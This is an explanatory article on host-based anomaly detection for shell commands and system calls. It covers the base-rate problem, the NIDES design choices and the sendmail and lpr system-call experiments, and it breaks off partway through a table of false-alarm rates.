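# Anomaly detection in sequences of shell commands, from classical intrusion detection to AI agents

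## Does an unusual command mean an attack?

Host-based intrusion detection looks for attacks in a computer's own activity rather than in its network traffic. One approach, anomaly detection, learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. The idea goes back to 1980. Researchers have since tried it on the requests that programs make to the operating system, on the commands that people type and, recently, on the commands of AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task by running commands in a loop. In all of these settings, flagged activity may be an attack or legitimate work that the monitor has not seen before.

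Suppose that these two lines turn up one evening in the log of a database server:

```
tar -czf /tmp/data.tar.gz /usr/local/pgsql/data
scp /tmp/data.tar.gz admin@10.0.4.17:/srv/
```

The first command packs the PostgreSQL database's data directory into a compressed archive, and the second copies that archive to another machine. Nobody has run either command on this server before.

An administrator moving the database to new hardware might well type this exact command, and so might a thief. *File System Level Backup*, a chapter of PostgreSQL's official manual, gives nearly the same `tar` command as its example of a backup. MITRE ATT&CK's *Archive Collected Data* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists dozens of groups and malicious programs that pack up data with ordinary tools before stealing it. The hacking group Sea Turtle used `tar` on a victim's email, and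 the attackers in the APT41 DUST campaign compressed data from Oracle databases with a similar tool, `rar`.

The surrounding commands only partly help to distinguish a migration from a theft. According to the PostgreSQL documentation, a plain copy of the directory is usable only if the database is shut down first, so a shutdown just before the `tar` command would point towards a migration. But the same chapter describes another method, in which the administrator runs the copying tool `rsync` once while the database is running and again after shutting it down. Between those two runs, a legitimate migration can look just like a theft. Knowing whether 10.0.4.17 is the company's new server would help far more, but the command line doesn't contain that information.

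### What the logs record and leave out

A shell is a program that reads such lines and carries them out. GNU's *What is a shell?* explains that users of Bash, a widely used shell, can type commands one at a time or put them in a file, called a script, for the shell to run. A command line consists of a program name (`tar`), options (`-czf`) and arguments (here, the archive and the directory). Most command lines start a separate program, but a few, such as `cd`, which changes the current directory, run inside the shell.

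A running program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or reach the network. Each request to the kernel is a system call. Linux man-pages' *syscalls(2)* lists several hundred kinds, including `open`, `read` and `execve`, which starts a new program. System calls record activity in finer detail than shell commands do, since archiving a large database takes one command line but a great many system calls.

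Logs differ in what they record about a command. Bash keeps a history of what the user typed, by default the last 500 commands, and writes it to disk when the session ends. GNU's *Bash History Facilities* notes that Bash stores each line before replacing variables with their values. The history therefore shows `tar -czf $OUT $SRC` as typed, and an investigator needs another source to learn which files the user archived. Timestamps are optional. The user can also exclude chosen commands, or clear one variable so that nothing is saved, so the history is weak evidence against anyone who knows these settings.

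Unix accounting logs are harder to avoid but record less detail. Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001), in *Computer Intrusion*, used one to study how to detect people using someone else's account. Each entry gave the program's name, the user, the terminal, the times and the computing resources used, but the researchers did not collect arguments because of privacy concerns. Such a log would reduce the evening's events to a few program names, such as `tar` and `scp`, and would not show that a database was involved. The study's log also included commands that nobody had typed, because running a script added an entry for every command in it.

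The Linux audit system can capture much more. In an example from Red Hat's *Auditing the system*, a user tries to display a protected file with `cat`, and the attempt produces four records, which cover the failed system call, the current directory, the file's path, and the full command line. The system call record includes the account the user first logged in with, even if he has since switched accounts. Another record type, described in Red Hat's *Audit Record Types*, holds the arguments passed to `execve`. But the audit system logs only what its rules select, and heavy logging can slow the machine. Windows has a comparable log of program starts, but Turner notes in *Command line process auditing* that it omits the command line unless an administrator turns that setting on. He also warns that arguments can contain passwords, which anyone with access to the log can then read.

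Even the fullest of these logs has no field for why somebody ran the command.

### Signature rules and anomaly detectors

Signature rules are hand-written patterns used to search logs for behaviour already known to be suspicious. MITRE's *Command Line Usage of Archiving Software* (2013) looks for the names of archiving programs. It also looks for the option `a`, which tells two of them to create an archive, because an attacker may have renamed the program. A newer rule in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Archive Collected Data* (2025) matches a short list of Windows archiving tools. It gives "Legitimate user activity" as a source of false positives, which covers nearly everything people do with these tools. The list of tools does not include `tar`, so the rule would not match the example above, whichever reading is true.

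Signature rules are quick and their alarms are easy to explain, but someone has to anticipate each attack and keep the rules up to date. An anomaly detector needs no list of attacks. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, describes its strategy as treating everything unusual for a given user or computer as suspect and worth investigating. It can therefore catch new attacks, and abuses of legitimate access that are hard to write down as rules. However, an attacker who proceeds gradually may train the detector to treat his activity as normal.

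The reasoning behind anomaly detectors comes from James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980). The company wrote the study for a customer whose computers already kept accounting records for billing, and proposed using those records for security too. It assumed that a person's use of a computer (the hours, the amount of data, the files and programs) stays within measurable ranges. The computer can't distinguish a masquerader, somebody working under another person's name and password, from the legitimate user. But the masquerader's use adds to the owner's, so it ought to show up at odd hours, in odd volumes or on files that the owner never touches. In 1987 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning generalized this to the assumption that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves abnormal use of the system, so abnormal use can reveal security violations.

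This assumption is that attacks are abnormal. An alarm relies on the converse, that abnormal commands are attacks, which does not follow. Every theft of this database could involve an unusual `tar` command even if most unusual `tar` commands were legitimate.

The 1980 design already had this problem. The prototype reported a session if any measurement was more than 2.58 standard deviations from the average of earlier sessions with the same programs and files. If a measurement follows a normal distribution, about one harmless session in a hundred falls outside that range on that measurement (the study gives five in a hundred). James P. Anderson Co. also wanted the system to report any job that used a set of files not seen before, which would include every first migration.

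### Unusual is not the same as malicious

Whether an event is usual and whether it is harmless are separate matters, which gives four combinations. The single command `tar -cf backup.tar /usr/local/pgsql/data` can fall into any of them:

| | Harmless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | The nightly backup job runs it. | The backup operator runs it as on any other night, but keeps a copy to sell. |
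| Unusual | An administrator runs it for the server's first migration. | An intruder runs it from a developer's stolen account. |

An anomaly detector can tell whether a command is unusual, but the people who answer its alarms need to know whether the command is part of an attack. Whether a command counts as unusual also depends on the profile, the learned description of normal behaviour with which the detector compares it. The same command can be routine for the backup account and unusual for the developer's.

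A legitimate user who misuses his access may leave records with no abnormal pattern, so an anomaly detector can miss him. James P. Anderson Co. acknowledged this in its study and saw no statistical way to catch small abuses such as printing Snoopy calendars. The company expected to notice such a user only if he took far more data or computer time than usual, or opened files outside his job. An intruder who gains full control of the machine is even harder to detect, because he can switch off the recording.

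Commands in the harmless but unusual cell cause the false alarms, and they are of two kinds. Novel administration is legitimate work that is not yet in the profile, such as the migration, a new monitoring tool or an emergency repair. Benign oddity is a harmless command that is rare because of its form, such as `gti status` typed for `git status`, or a single line that deletes four hundred files by naming each one.

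Benign oddities and novel administration need different remedies. A person can usually dismiss a benign oddity by looking at the line, and a program can dismiss some of them, for instance by ignoring how many file names follow a command. The choice of log also affects which oddities appear. A mistyped command name stays in the shell history but leaves no `execve` record, because it starts no program. Novel administration is harder to clear. The migration commands are rare because of what they do, and a thief would do the same things, so somebody has to consult a change request or ask the administrator.

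Many rare commands in real data are harmless. Among the commands that Schonlau and colleagues collected from 50 users, almost half of the distinct names appeared in only one user's history. Those names made up just 3 percent of all the commands issued, but a detector that treated each one as suspicious when another user ran it would have raised many alarms. The data included only program names, and far more lines would have been unique if it had also included arguments.

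### Scores, thresholds and a count of 1,000 events

An anomaly detector compares each new event with the profile and gives it an anomaly score, which measures how far the event departs from normal. An event with a high score is an outlier, whatever its cause. When the score passes a chosen threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

In a small example from the 1980 study, James P. Anderson Co. counted how often each of five users logged on in every hour of two days about twenty days apart. It used one day as the profile, squared the difference for each hour and added up the squares. The five scores were 0, 8, 107, 11 and 41. A threshold anywhere between 11 and 41 would put two of the users on the list for investigation. The scores show only that these two kept less regular hours, which either a masquerader or a deadline could cause. According to the study, the time of use is no help for a person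 who logs on at all hours of the day and night.

An anomaly score can come from a pre-trained language model instead of counts. Such a model is a neural network that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict each next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It gives low probabilities to the pieces of a command line that is unlike the text it learned from, so the line's improbability, called its surprise, can serve as an anomaly score.

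Whatever produces the score, the same four numbers describe how well the alarms work. Take an invented log of 1,000 events, 20 of them attacks:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless events | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of events that are attacks, in this log 20 of 1,000, or 2 percent. The hit rate is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, here 16 of 20, or 80 percent. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless events that raise an alarm, here 49 of 980, or 5 percent. Precision, which Axelsson calls the Bayesian detection rate, is the share of alarms raised by attacks, here 16 of 65, or about 25 percent.

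If 2 percent of events are attacks, a detector that catches four in five attacks and flags 5 percent of harmless events will be wrong about three out of four times it raises an alarm. The 5 percent false alarm rate is the share of harmless events that are flagged, though it is easily misread as the share of alarms that are false. The gap between the two figures is even larger when attacks are much rarer than 2 percent, as Axelsson assumes.

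A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. If it cuts the false alarms from 49 to 10 and the hits from 16 to 10, precision doubles to 50 percent, but half of the attacks now pass unnoticed. Better filtering of harmless oddities would raise precision without missing more attacks. If 19 of the original 49 false alarms were typing errors and overlong lines, removing them would raise precision from 25 to 35 percent, though the 30 caused by novel administrative work would remain.

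These figures also depend on the unit of analysis, or what counts as one event. James P. Anderson Co. chose the whole job or session as the natural unit, while Schonlau and colleagues scored blocks of 100 commands. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, 10,000 harmless commands produce about one false alarm if they are scored in blocks of 100, and about 100 if they are scored individually. The unit also determines what a detector can detect. On a busy server, `tar` and `scp` may each be common, so only a detector that examines them together can flag it as unusual when someone archives the database directory and copies the archive to a new machine.

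## What probability theory says about alarms for rare events

On most computers, attacks are far rarer than the 2 percent in the invented log of 1,000 events. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) worked out how this rarity affects precision. He published a longer version in 2000.

Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 10,000, and a medical test for it gives the right answer for 99 percent of the sick and 99 percent of the healthy. Of a million people, 100 have the disease and 99 of those test positive, but so do 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy people. Somebody who tests positive therefore has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill. People usually guess a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

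### Two intrusions in a million records

Axelsson then imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. Its audit system writes about 1,000,000 records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, a figure he estimated from an earlier study of the traces that intrusions leave in system logs. So 20 of the 1,000,000 daily records belong to an intrusion, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

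Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the precision:

```
                        base rate × hit rate
precision = ---------------------------------------------------------
            base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate
```

If a detector catches every intrusion and has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the numerator is 0.00002 and the denominator is about 0.00003, so roughly 66 percent of alarms are real. If it catches only 70 percent of intrusions, the numerator falls to 0.000014, the denominator to about 0.000024, and precision to 58 percent.

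Axelsson treated ten records as one event, so the installation produces 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions.

| False alarm rate | False alarms per day | Precision if all intrusions raise an alarm | Precision if 70% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 66% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |

The hit rate makes little difference here. Raising it from 70 to 100 percent adds eight points of precision in the best row, whereas moving up one row adds more than forty. As a rule of thumb, most alarms are real only if the false alarm rate is below the base rate multiplied by the hit rate. That rule does not depend on Axelsson's figures, which he called subjective.

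The absence of an alarm, by contrast, is almost always correct, but only because intrusions are so rare. A detector that never raised an alarm would also be correct for 99,998 of every 100,000 events.

Whether 58 percent is good enough depends on the person who answers the alarms. Axelsson assumed a single security officer with other duties, who could tolerate about half of the alarms being false. He found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most people would have stopped trusting the device by the time half of its alarms were false. An officer might be able to investigate a hundred false alarms a day, but Axelsson thought that one who found two real intrusions among them would soon stop looking. He also repeated old advice that burglars should tackle an electronic alarm during working hours,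 when the guards are used to false alarms.

Axelsson compared this target with published test results. Anomaly detectors that modelled behaviour with simple statistics had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some detectors trained on system calls came close to the target. He expected the base rate to keep falling, because faster computers would write more records and intrusions would probably not increase as fast.

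### What counts as one event

Axelsson acknowledged that his scenario doesn't fit some anomaly detectors well. A detector that distinguishes between users is meant to catch someone using a stolen identity, and such a masquerader may affect far more than ten records. He still thought the scenario was useful for more immediate attacks, where nobody has had a chance to observe the intruder beforehand.

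Suppose a masquerader spends the day in a stolen account and produces 2,000 of the installation's 100,000 events. With a hit rate of 70 percent and a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the detector raises 1,400 true alarms and 98 false ones. Its precision is now 93 percent, compared with 1.4 percent before. But the true alarms all concern one person, while the false ones could lead the security officer to investigate most of the users in the building.

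Counting one user's whole day as a single event avoids this distortion. If the installation has 25 users and the two intrusions affect different accounts, the base rate is 2 in 25, or 8 percent. A false alarm rate of 1 percent, which was too high to be useful when events were judged individually, now produces about one false alarm every four days, and precision is 86 percent at the same hit rate.

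With a whole day as the unit, the detector has to judge about 4,000 events together and raise a false alarm on only one harmless day in a hundred. If it scored the events separately, and any one of them could raise the day's alarm, each score would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 400,000 (assuming independent errors). A larger unit therefore helps only if the detector can combine the evidence within it. A verdict on the whole day also comes too late to stop a theft that morning.

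In *The NIDES Statistical Component*, Javitz and Valdes (1994) distinguished these two ways of counting false alarms for NIDES, an intrusion detection system developed at the research institute SRI International. One false alarm rate is the share of a normal user's audit records that exceed the threshold. The other is the chance that a normal user exceeds it at least once in an average day. Multiplying the second rate by the number of users gives a rough estimate of how many false leads the security officer will have to follow each day, but NIDES used only the first rate at the time.

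### The rarer command can be the less suspicious one

The base-rate argument applies to every kind of alarm, including those from signature rules. Anomaly detectors have a further problem, which would remain even if false alarms cost nothing. It appears when Bayes' theorem is written as odds:

```
odds that an event is an attack =
    odds before seeing it × P(event given attack) / P(event given normal)
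```

An anomaly detector learns from normal activity, so its score estimates only the denominator of that fraction and leaves out the numerator, which is how often attackers do the same thing.

Take the misspelt `gti status` and the command that archives the database directory, with invented frequencies and Axelsson's base rate as the starting odds:

| | `gti status` | `tar -czf /tmp/data.tar.gz /usr/local/pgsql/data` |
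|---|---|---|
| Frequency among harmless commands | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Frequency among attackers' commands | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Ratio of attack to normal | 1 | 200 |
| Odds of an attack | 1 to 50,000 | 1 to 250 |

The typing error is ten times rarer than the `tar` command, so an anomaly detector ranks it as more alarming. But attackers mistype `git` as often as anybody else, so the error is not evidence of an attack. The `tar` command is 200 times more suspicious, and any threshold low enough to flag it will also flag the typing error. Even so, the `tar` command is harmless in about 250 cases out of 251, because attacks are so rare.

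If attackers were equally likely to use every possible command, the ratio's numerator would be constant and the rarest command would always be the most suspicious. Milder assumptions lead to the same conclusion if they make the ratio rise as commands become rarer. A profile of normal behaviour cannot confirm any of these assumptions, because they are about attackers.

Javitz and Valdes, who designed the statistical part of the intrusion detection system NIDES, cited the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem from the 1930s about telling two known probability distributions apart. It shows that, for any permitted false alarm rate, the best test flags the events with the highest ratio of attack probability to normal probability. They nevertheless decided not to model intruders, and described this as probably the most influential decision in their design. They had too little data on real intrusions,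 doubted that other users' normal work was a good substitute, and expected future intruders to try new methods. The statistical part therefore flagged any departure from the user's own habits, regardless of how often an intruder would do the same thing. A separate set of expert rules dealt with known attacks.

A detector built without a model of attackers still depends on an assumption about them. Javitz and Valdes pointed out that most reasonable tests are optimal, or nearly so, against some distribution of attacks, which can be found by working backwards from what the test flags. They thought their own test would do particularly well against attacks spread evenly over all possible behaviour, but they saw no good reason to expect real attacks to be distributed that way.

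Even the half of the ratio that describes normal behavior is hard to estimate. A user with 100 commands and 1,000 files has 100,000 possible pairs, and adding the time of day, the host and the resources used brings the number of combinations into the trillions. Javitz and Valdes wrote that the user would have left the job before anyone had collected enough data. NIDES therefore scored each measure separately and combined the results, so it could miss odd combinations. For example, if a user only ever ran one command on one file and a second command on another, an intruder who swapped the two files would raise no alarm.

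In *Statistical Foundations of Audit Trail Analysis for the Detection of Computer Misuse*, Helman and Liepins (1993) modeled legitimate use and misuse as two random processes and proved that the difference between them limits how accurate any detector can be, whatever score it uses. For example, if a backup operator runs the usual command and later sells the copy, the command log is the same as for a legitimate backup, so no analysis of that log can reveal the misuse.

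### The same problem in the statistics of novelty detection

Statisticians and machine learning researchers have faced the same problem of the missing half of the ratio in other fields. A common method fits a probability density to normal data and flags new points where the density is low. *Deep Active Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2018) illustrates the difficulty with a dense cluster of points next to a scatter of isolated ones. The anomalies could be the cluster, the scatter or some of each, and the data alone are not enough to determine which. An intruder's script that runs the same command 500 times would form such a cluster, and a detector that looked only for isolated commands would miss it.

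In principle, knowing the distribution of anomalies as well as that of normal data settles which points to flag. *Bagged Regularized k-Distances for Anomaly Detection* (2023) cites a 2005 result by Steinwart and colleagues, who identify anomalies as the points where the normal density is low relative to the density of anomalies. If nobody can specify the anomalies, no single test is best against all of them. *Anomaly Detection with Density Estimation* (2020) acknowledges this limit in a search for unknown physics. Given enough data, its method is optimal for rejecting the claim that the data contain only familiar background, but it is probably not optimal for finding any particular new effect.

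*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that even a perfect model of normal behaviour is not enough to guarantee that anomalies are detected. Density measures how much probability lies within a small region relative to the region's size, so it changes when the same data are expressed in different coordinates. Stretching a region lowers its density, and squeezing it raises it. A suitable change of coordinates can therefore reverse the ranking of points by density without losing any information about them.

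The proof covers continuous data. Commands are discrete, so renaming them doesn't change their probabilities. But a designer faces a similar choice in deciding whether to treat all `tar` commands as one event or to separate them by their arguments, since a command that is unique with its arguments may be common without them. The proof applies more directly to detectors that first turn each command into a point in a continuous space.

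Experiments show that a probability score can differ greatly from people's sense of what is strange. *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (2019) reports that models trained on one collection of images gave higher likelihoods to images from a quite different collection. The scores depended heavily on complexity, and simple images always scored as the most likely. Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found a related effect in bacterial DNA, where general background statistics influenced the score, and largely corrected it by using a ratio of likelihoods instead. The same distortion can affect the score of a command line that names four hundred files, because each extra name makes the whole line less probable, whatever its purpose.

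### More layers, more false alarms

Adding more detectors reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, who developed a detector for system calls, explained in *Lightweight Intrusion Detection for Networked Operating Systems* why this happens. Suppose that an intruder has to pass L layers of defence, and that each layer misses the intruder with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that every layer misses the intruder is p^L, while the expected number of false alarms is L times that of a single layer.

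Three layers that each catch 70 percent of intrusions reduce the share that escapes from 30 percent to 2.7 percent. But if each layer has a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the combined rate is about 3 in 100,000, and precision in Axelsson's installation falls from 58 to 39 percent. For this reason, Hofmeyr and colleagues preferred a detector that missed some attacks to one that raised more false alarms, since other layers could catch the attacks it missed.

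Requiring all three layers to agree before raising an alarm would catch only 34 percent of intrusions, but it would nearly eliminate false alarms if the layers erred independently. They probably would not do so when administrators perform new tasks. A first database migration involves an unusual command, data volume and destination, so separate detectors for each could all raise false alarms at once. Missed attacks may also be correlated, because an intruder careful enough to get past one layer is more likely to get past the next.

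### A month of real commands

Landry's (1994) US Air Force master's thesis, *Improving Intrusion Detection in Unix-Based Networks*, offers a small check on these calculations. He monitored two computers in an open lab for a month without telling their 109 users. His program searched 145,066 commands for signatures of known attacks and raised 18 alarms. He observed no actual attacks, so every alarm was false.

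Three alarms came from `mount`, which attaches a disk or other file system to the computer, and four from `su`, which switches to another user's identity. The system administrator caused all seven. The other eleven came from `rsh`, which runs a command on another machine, and the lab allowed its users to do that.

The false alarm rate was about 1 in 8,000 commands, roughly twelve times Axelsson's target, though he counted groups of ten audit records rather than single commands. Landry considered 18 false alarms in a month a small number, and a person could easily deal with them. But for even half of the alarms to be real, the rules would have had to catch 18 attacks in that month on two computers. The rules might also have missed attacks. In staged tests they could detect only 7 of the 11 kinds, mainly because the accounting log left out commands that ran inside the shell or inside another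 program.

Landry also looked for programs that used unusually large amounts of processor time, as password-cracking tools do. Only about 1 command in 800 took more than 100 seconds, and he attributed all of the heaviest ones to normal work. The mathematics program Matlab appeared most often. He estimated that an administrator with 50 computers would have to check 33 such programs a day.

The month's one real discovery came from the daily profile Landry's program produced of the kinds of software each person used, rather than from the signatures or the processor times. One day the profile showed programming on a friend's account. Landry knew that the friend had not been programming lately and asked him about it, and the friend admitted lending the account to somebody else. A departure from normal behaviour did reveal a masquerader, much as the 1980 study had suggested it could, but only because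 Landry knew what his friend was working on.

### Nine assumptions

Gates and Taylor (2006), in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, argued that researchers had applied Denning's assumption of 1987 to computer networks almost unaltered and added several more of their own. They listed nine and disputed them all:

| Assumption | Objection |
|---|---|
| Attacks are anomalous. | Intruders can find a detector's blind spots and adapt their attacks to them. |
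| Attacks are rare. | On one day at one laboratory, connection attempts by outside scanners outnumbered successful incoming connections by more than two to one. |
| Anomalous activity is malicious. | Of eight kinds of network anomaly in one study, four were legitimate. |
| Attack-free training data exist. | Live traffic contains attacks, which a detector may learn as normal. |
| Simulated data are representative. | A widely used simulated data set lacked harmless anomalies. |
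| Network traffic stays the same. | It changes constantly, and few studies explain how to retrain the detector. |
| False alarm rates above 1% are acceptable. | Even 1% can mean thousands of alarms a day. |
| Everyone agrees on what is malicious. | File sharing may be forbidden at a military site and normal at a university. |
| Administrators can interpret anomalies. | They are short of time and already have known threats to deal with. |

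Most of the evidence concerns networks, and not all of it applies to shell commands. Scanners flood a network with connection attempts, but a computer that ignores them runs no commands as a result, so attacks can be common on the network and rare in the command log. Precision improves where attacks are common, but an administrator who considers scans a nuisance gains little from thousands of correct alarms about them.

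The objection to treating anomalies as malicious carries over much better. Gates and Taylor mention a 1990 study of network anomalies in a computer science department, which found that none was malicious. The causes included a malfunctioning machine, a new protocol and a graduate student's project. Gates and Taylor allow that Denning's assumption may have been correct for single computers in 1987, but Landry's heavy Matlab jobs suggest that by 1994 it was already unsafe to treat unusual activity on a single computer as malicious.

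Gates and Taylor also criticized how researchers reported false alarms. One study gave rates of 4 and 14 percent without making clear whether they were based on packets, sessions or something else. Another reported a false alarm rate of up to "only" 4.6 percent. According to USENIX's report on the 2006 workshop where Gates and Taylor presented their criticisms, several commentators said the rate acceptable to people who run real systems is close to zero.

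One of their recommendations was to decide first which malicious activities matter, then ask which features of those activities might look anomalous, and search for those features. This supplies some of the information about attackers that was missing from the odds formula.

### Ranking alarms and waiting for more evidence

Defenders of anomaly detection can best reply that nobody has to treat a single alarm as proof of an intrusion. NIDES had several alert levels, and Javitz and Valdes suggested that a security officer might ignore the lowest and ask to be notified only of levels that produced, on average, three false alerts a day. Ranking alerts this way limits the officer's workload, but a ranking based only on rarity does not necessarily put the most dangerous events first. Gates and Taylor warned that the most anomalous events may not be those that matter most to an administrator.

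Accumulating evidence over a session is a stronger answer. Suppose an intruder is behind 1 session in 10,000, and a detector scores each session in blocks of commands, flagging 70 percent of an intruder's blocks and 1 percent of legitimate ones. Each alarm multiplies the odds of an intrusion by 70. The probability of an intrusion is 0.7 percent after one alarm, about 33 percent after two in a row, and 97 percent after three. Each block without an alarm reduces the odds by about 70 percent, so three alarms in a long and otherwise quiet session are much weaker evidence than three in a row.

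This calculation assumes that false alarms in different blocks are independent. But a migration can fill an evening with unfamiliar commands, so after the first alarm, the next two may add almost no evidence of an intrusion. Repeated alarms are strong evidence against isolated typing errors, but much weaker evidence against the possibility that an administrator is doing a new job.

Waiting also gives a real intruder more time. Ögüt, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2008), in *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, calculated how long a defender should wait after a signal before acting on it. The optimal policy was hard to apply in many situations, so they also derived a simpler, short-sighted version. In simulations, this version did better than policies often used in practice, including "m-strike" policies, which act after a set number of signals. *The Configuration and Waiting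 Time Policies for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) treats the waiting time and the detector's settings as one decision. This makes sense because a defender who intends to wait for further signals can use a more sensitive detector. But a thief who needs only `tar` and `scp` may finish before a third signal appears.

*A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) compares responding to an intrusion in progress with resetting the system from time to time, which requires no alarm. Depending on how attacks develop and how well the responses work, occasional resets can be the better policy in the long run, even if the detector never makes a mistake.

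## Experiments on the system calls of programs

The detectors that came close to Axelsson's target for false alarms monitored the system calls of individual programs rather than the activity of users. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) modelled this approach on the immune system in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*. The immune system distinguishes the body's own molecules from foreign ones by short fragments of protein. They chose short sequences of system calls as an equally simple marker of a program's own behaviour.

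Forrest and colleagues monitored only privileged programs, which have powers that ordinary users lack, because an intruder who subverts one can take over the whole machine. These programs are also more predictable than users. Each keeps doing the same job, such as delivering mail, while users do many different things and change their habits. A program's code also rarely changes, and its system calls are at fixed places in the code. The researchers therefore expected the short-range order of calls to stay consistent in normal use, and an attack exploiting a security hole to produce some unfamiliar short sequences.

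### Sliding a window along the calls

The 1996 method recorded which calls could follow which at each distance within a window. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, replaced this with exact runs of consecutive calls, or n-grams. Their example is a run of seven calls, without the arguments (`mmap` maps a file into memory):

```
open, read, mmap, mmap, open, read, mmap
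```

A window three calls wide fits this run in five positions. The first and last windows are identical, so the profile contains four sequences:

```
open, read, mmap
read, mmap, mmap
mmap, mmap, open
mmap, open, read
```

Suppose the program runs again and the sixth call is now `mmap` instead of `read`:

```
open, read, mmap, mmap, open, mmap, mmap
```

The first three windows are in the profile, but the last two, `mmap, open, mmap` and `open, mmap, mmap`, are not. The mismatch rate is therefore 2 out of 5, or 40 percent.

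The number of mismatches grows with the length of the recording, which is awkward for programs that run continuously. Hofmeyr and colleagues therefore also measured how far each window was from the nearest sequence in the profile. The Hamming distance between two sequences of equal length is the number of positions in which they differ. `mmap, open, mmap` differs from `mmap, open, read` only in the last position, so its minimum Hamming distance is 1. The other new window is also one call away from a known sequence. The score for the whole recording, called the normalised signal, is the largest of these minimum distances divided by the window length k:

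```
d_min(window) = smallest Hamming distance to any sequence in the profile
signal        = largest d_min in the recording / k
```

In the example, the signal is 1/3. The signal is 0 when every window is in the profile and 1 when at least one window differs in every position from every window in the profile.

### Attacks and faults with the same scores

To build a profile of `sendmail`, a complex and widely used mail program, the researchers sent 112 test messages that differed in such things as length, content and destination. Delivering them took more than 1.5 million system calls, but these contained only 1,318 different sequences of length 10. The program used 53 kinds of system call, which could form about 10^17 such sequences. The profile of the printing program `lpr` contained 198 sequences, and that of the file transfer server `ftpd` contained 1,017. Small profiles matter because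 no sequence would count as anomalous if the profile contained every possible one.

Hofmeyr and colleagues then recorded attacks on the three programs, along with a fault in which two mail accounts forward messages to each other in a loop.

| Recording | What happened | Windows not in the profile | Normalised signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| syslogd | Successful attack on `sendmail` | 17–30% | 0.7 |
| sunsendmailcp | Successful attack on `sendmail` | 25% | 0.6 |
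| decode | Successful attack on `sendmail` | 1–2% | 0.2–0.5 |
| lprcp | Successful attack on `lpr` | 9% | 0.5 |
| ftpd | Successful attack on `ftpd` | 38% | 0.7 |
| sm565a and sm5x | Failed attacks on `sendmail` | 22% and 33% | 0.6 |
| Forwarding loops | Harmless fault in `sendmail` | 10–18% | 0.4–0.6 |

Every attack produced an anomaly signal, including the two that failed, but the signal did not separate attacks from faults. A threshold of 0.2 catches every attack in the table but also every forwarding loop, while a threshold of 0.7 excludes the loops but catches only the syslogd and ftpd attacks. The decode attack scored lowest, probably because it relied on a feature of older versions of `sendmail`, which passed mail for a certain address to a program that unpacked files.

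The hope in the 1996 study was that faults would deviate from normal less than attacks do, and the first results partly supported this. With a window of six, 1.8 percent of the comparisons for a forwarding loop were mismatches. Four of the six recordings of successful `sendmail` attacks had mismatch rates between 3.4 and 4.2 percent, but the other two had rates of 0.3 and 1.5 percent, lower than the loop's.

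Hofmeyr and colleagues did not count the loops as false alarms. They distinguished legal behaviour, meaning anything the program's code allows, from normal behaviour, and wanted alarms for legal behaviour that pointed to a problem. An administrator may well find such an alarm useful, but still has to find out whether an intruder or two badly configured mailboxes caused it.

Another of their tests shows that a high score is weak evidence of danger. To check that the method could tell programs apart, they compared ordinary programs with the `sendmail` profile. The command `ls`, which lists the files in a directory, scored 0.6, and `ls -l` scored 1.0, higher than any attack. Both commands were harmless, but their system calls were very different from those `sendmail` makes when delivering mail.

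### Two weeks of print jobs

The `sendmail` tests could not measure false alarms, because the researchers had put all the normal test messages into the profile. To measure false alarms, they recorded two weeks of real `lpr` use on 77 machines at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a total of 2,766 print jobs. They could be fairly sure the recordings did not include the one `lpr` attack they knew of, because it takes 1,000 print jobs in quick succession and the lab never printed more than 200 in a day. They could not check for unknown attacks this way.

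With windows of 6 or 10 calls, the profile grew quickly at first and hardly at all after about 1,000 jobs, which is good evidence that `lpr` does a limited number of things at one site. The profile depends heavily on the site, however. A second recording covered 1,234 jobs over 13 weeks on one machine at the University of New Mexico, with the same program and operating system. The two profiles had only 141 six-call sequences in common, 29 percent of the MIT profile and 40 percent of the New Mexico one. The known attack still looked almost the same against both, since 16 of the 17 sequences it produced that were missing from the MIT profile were also missing from the New Mexico one.

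To estimate the false alarm rate, Hofmeyr and colleagues built profiles from some of the MIT jobs and tested them on the rest. They set the threshold at four differing calls out of ten, the highest that still caught the known attack.

| Jobs in the profile | How they were chosen | False alarms per job | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | At random, repeated 100 times | 0.01 | 2 |
| 1,400 | At random | 0.005 | 1 |
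| 700 | The first 700 recorded | 0.004 | Just under 1 |

(The study lists only six false alarms for the last of these tests, which would make the rate about 0.003.)

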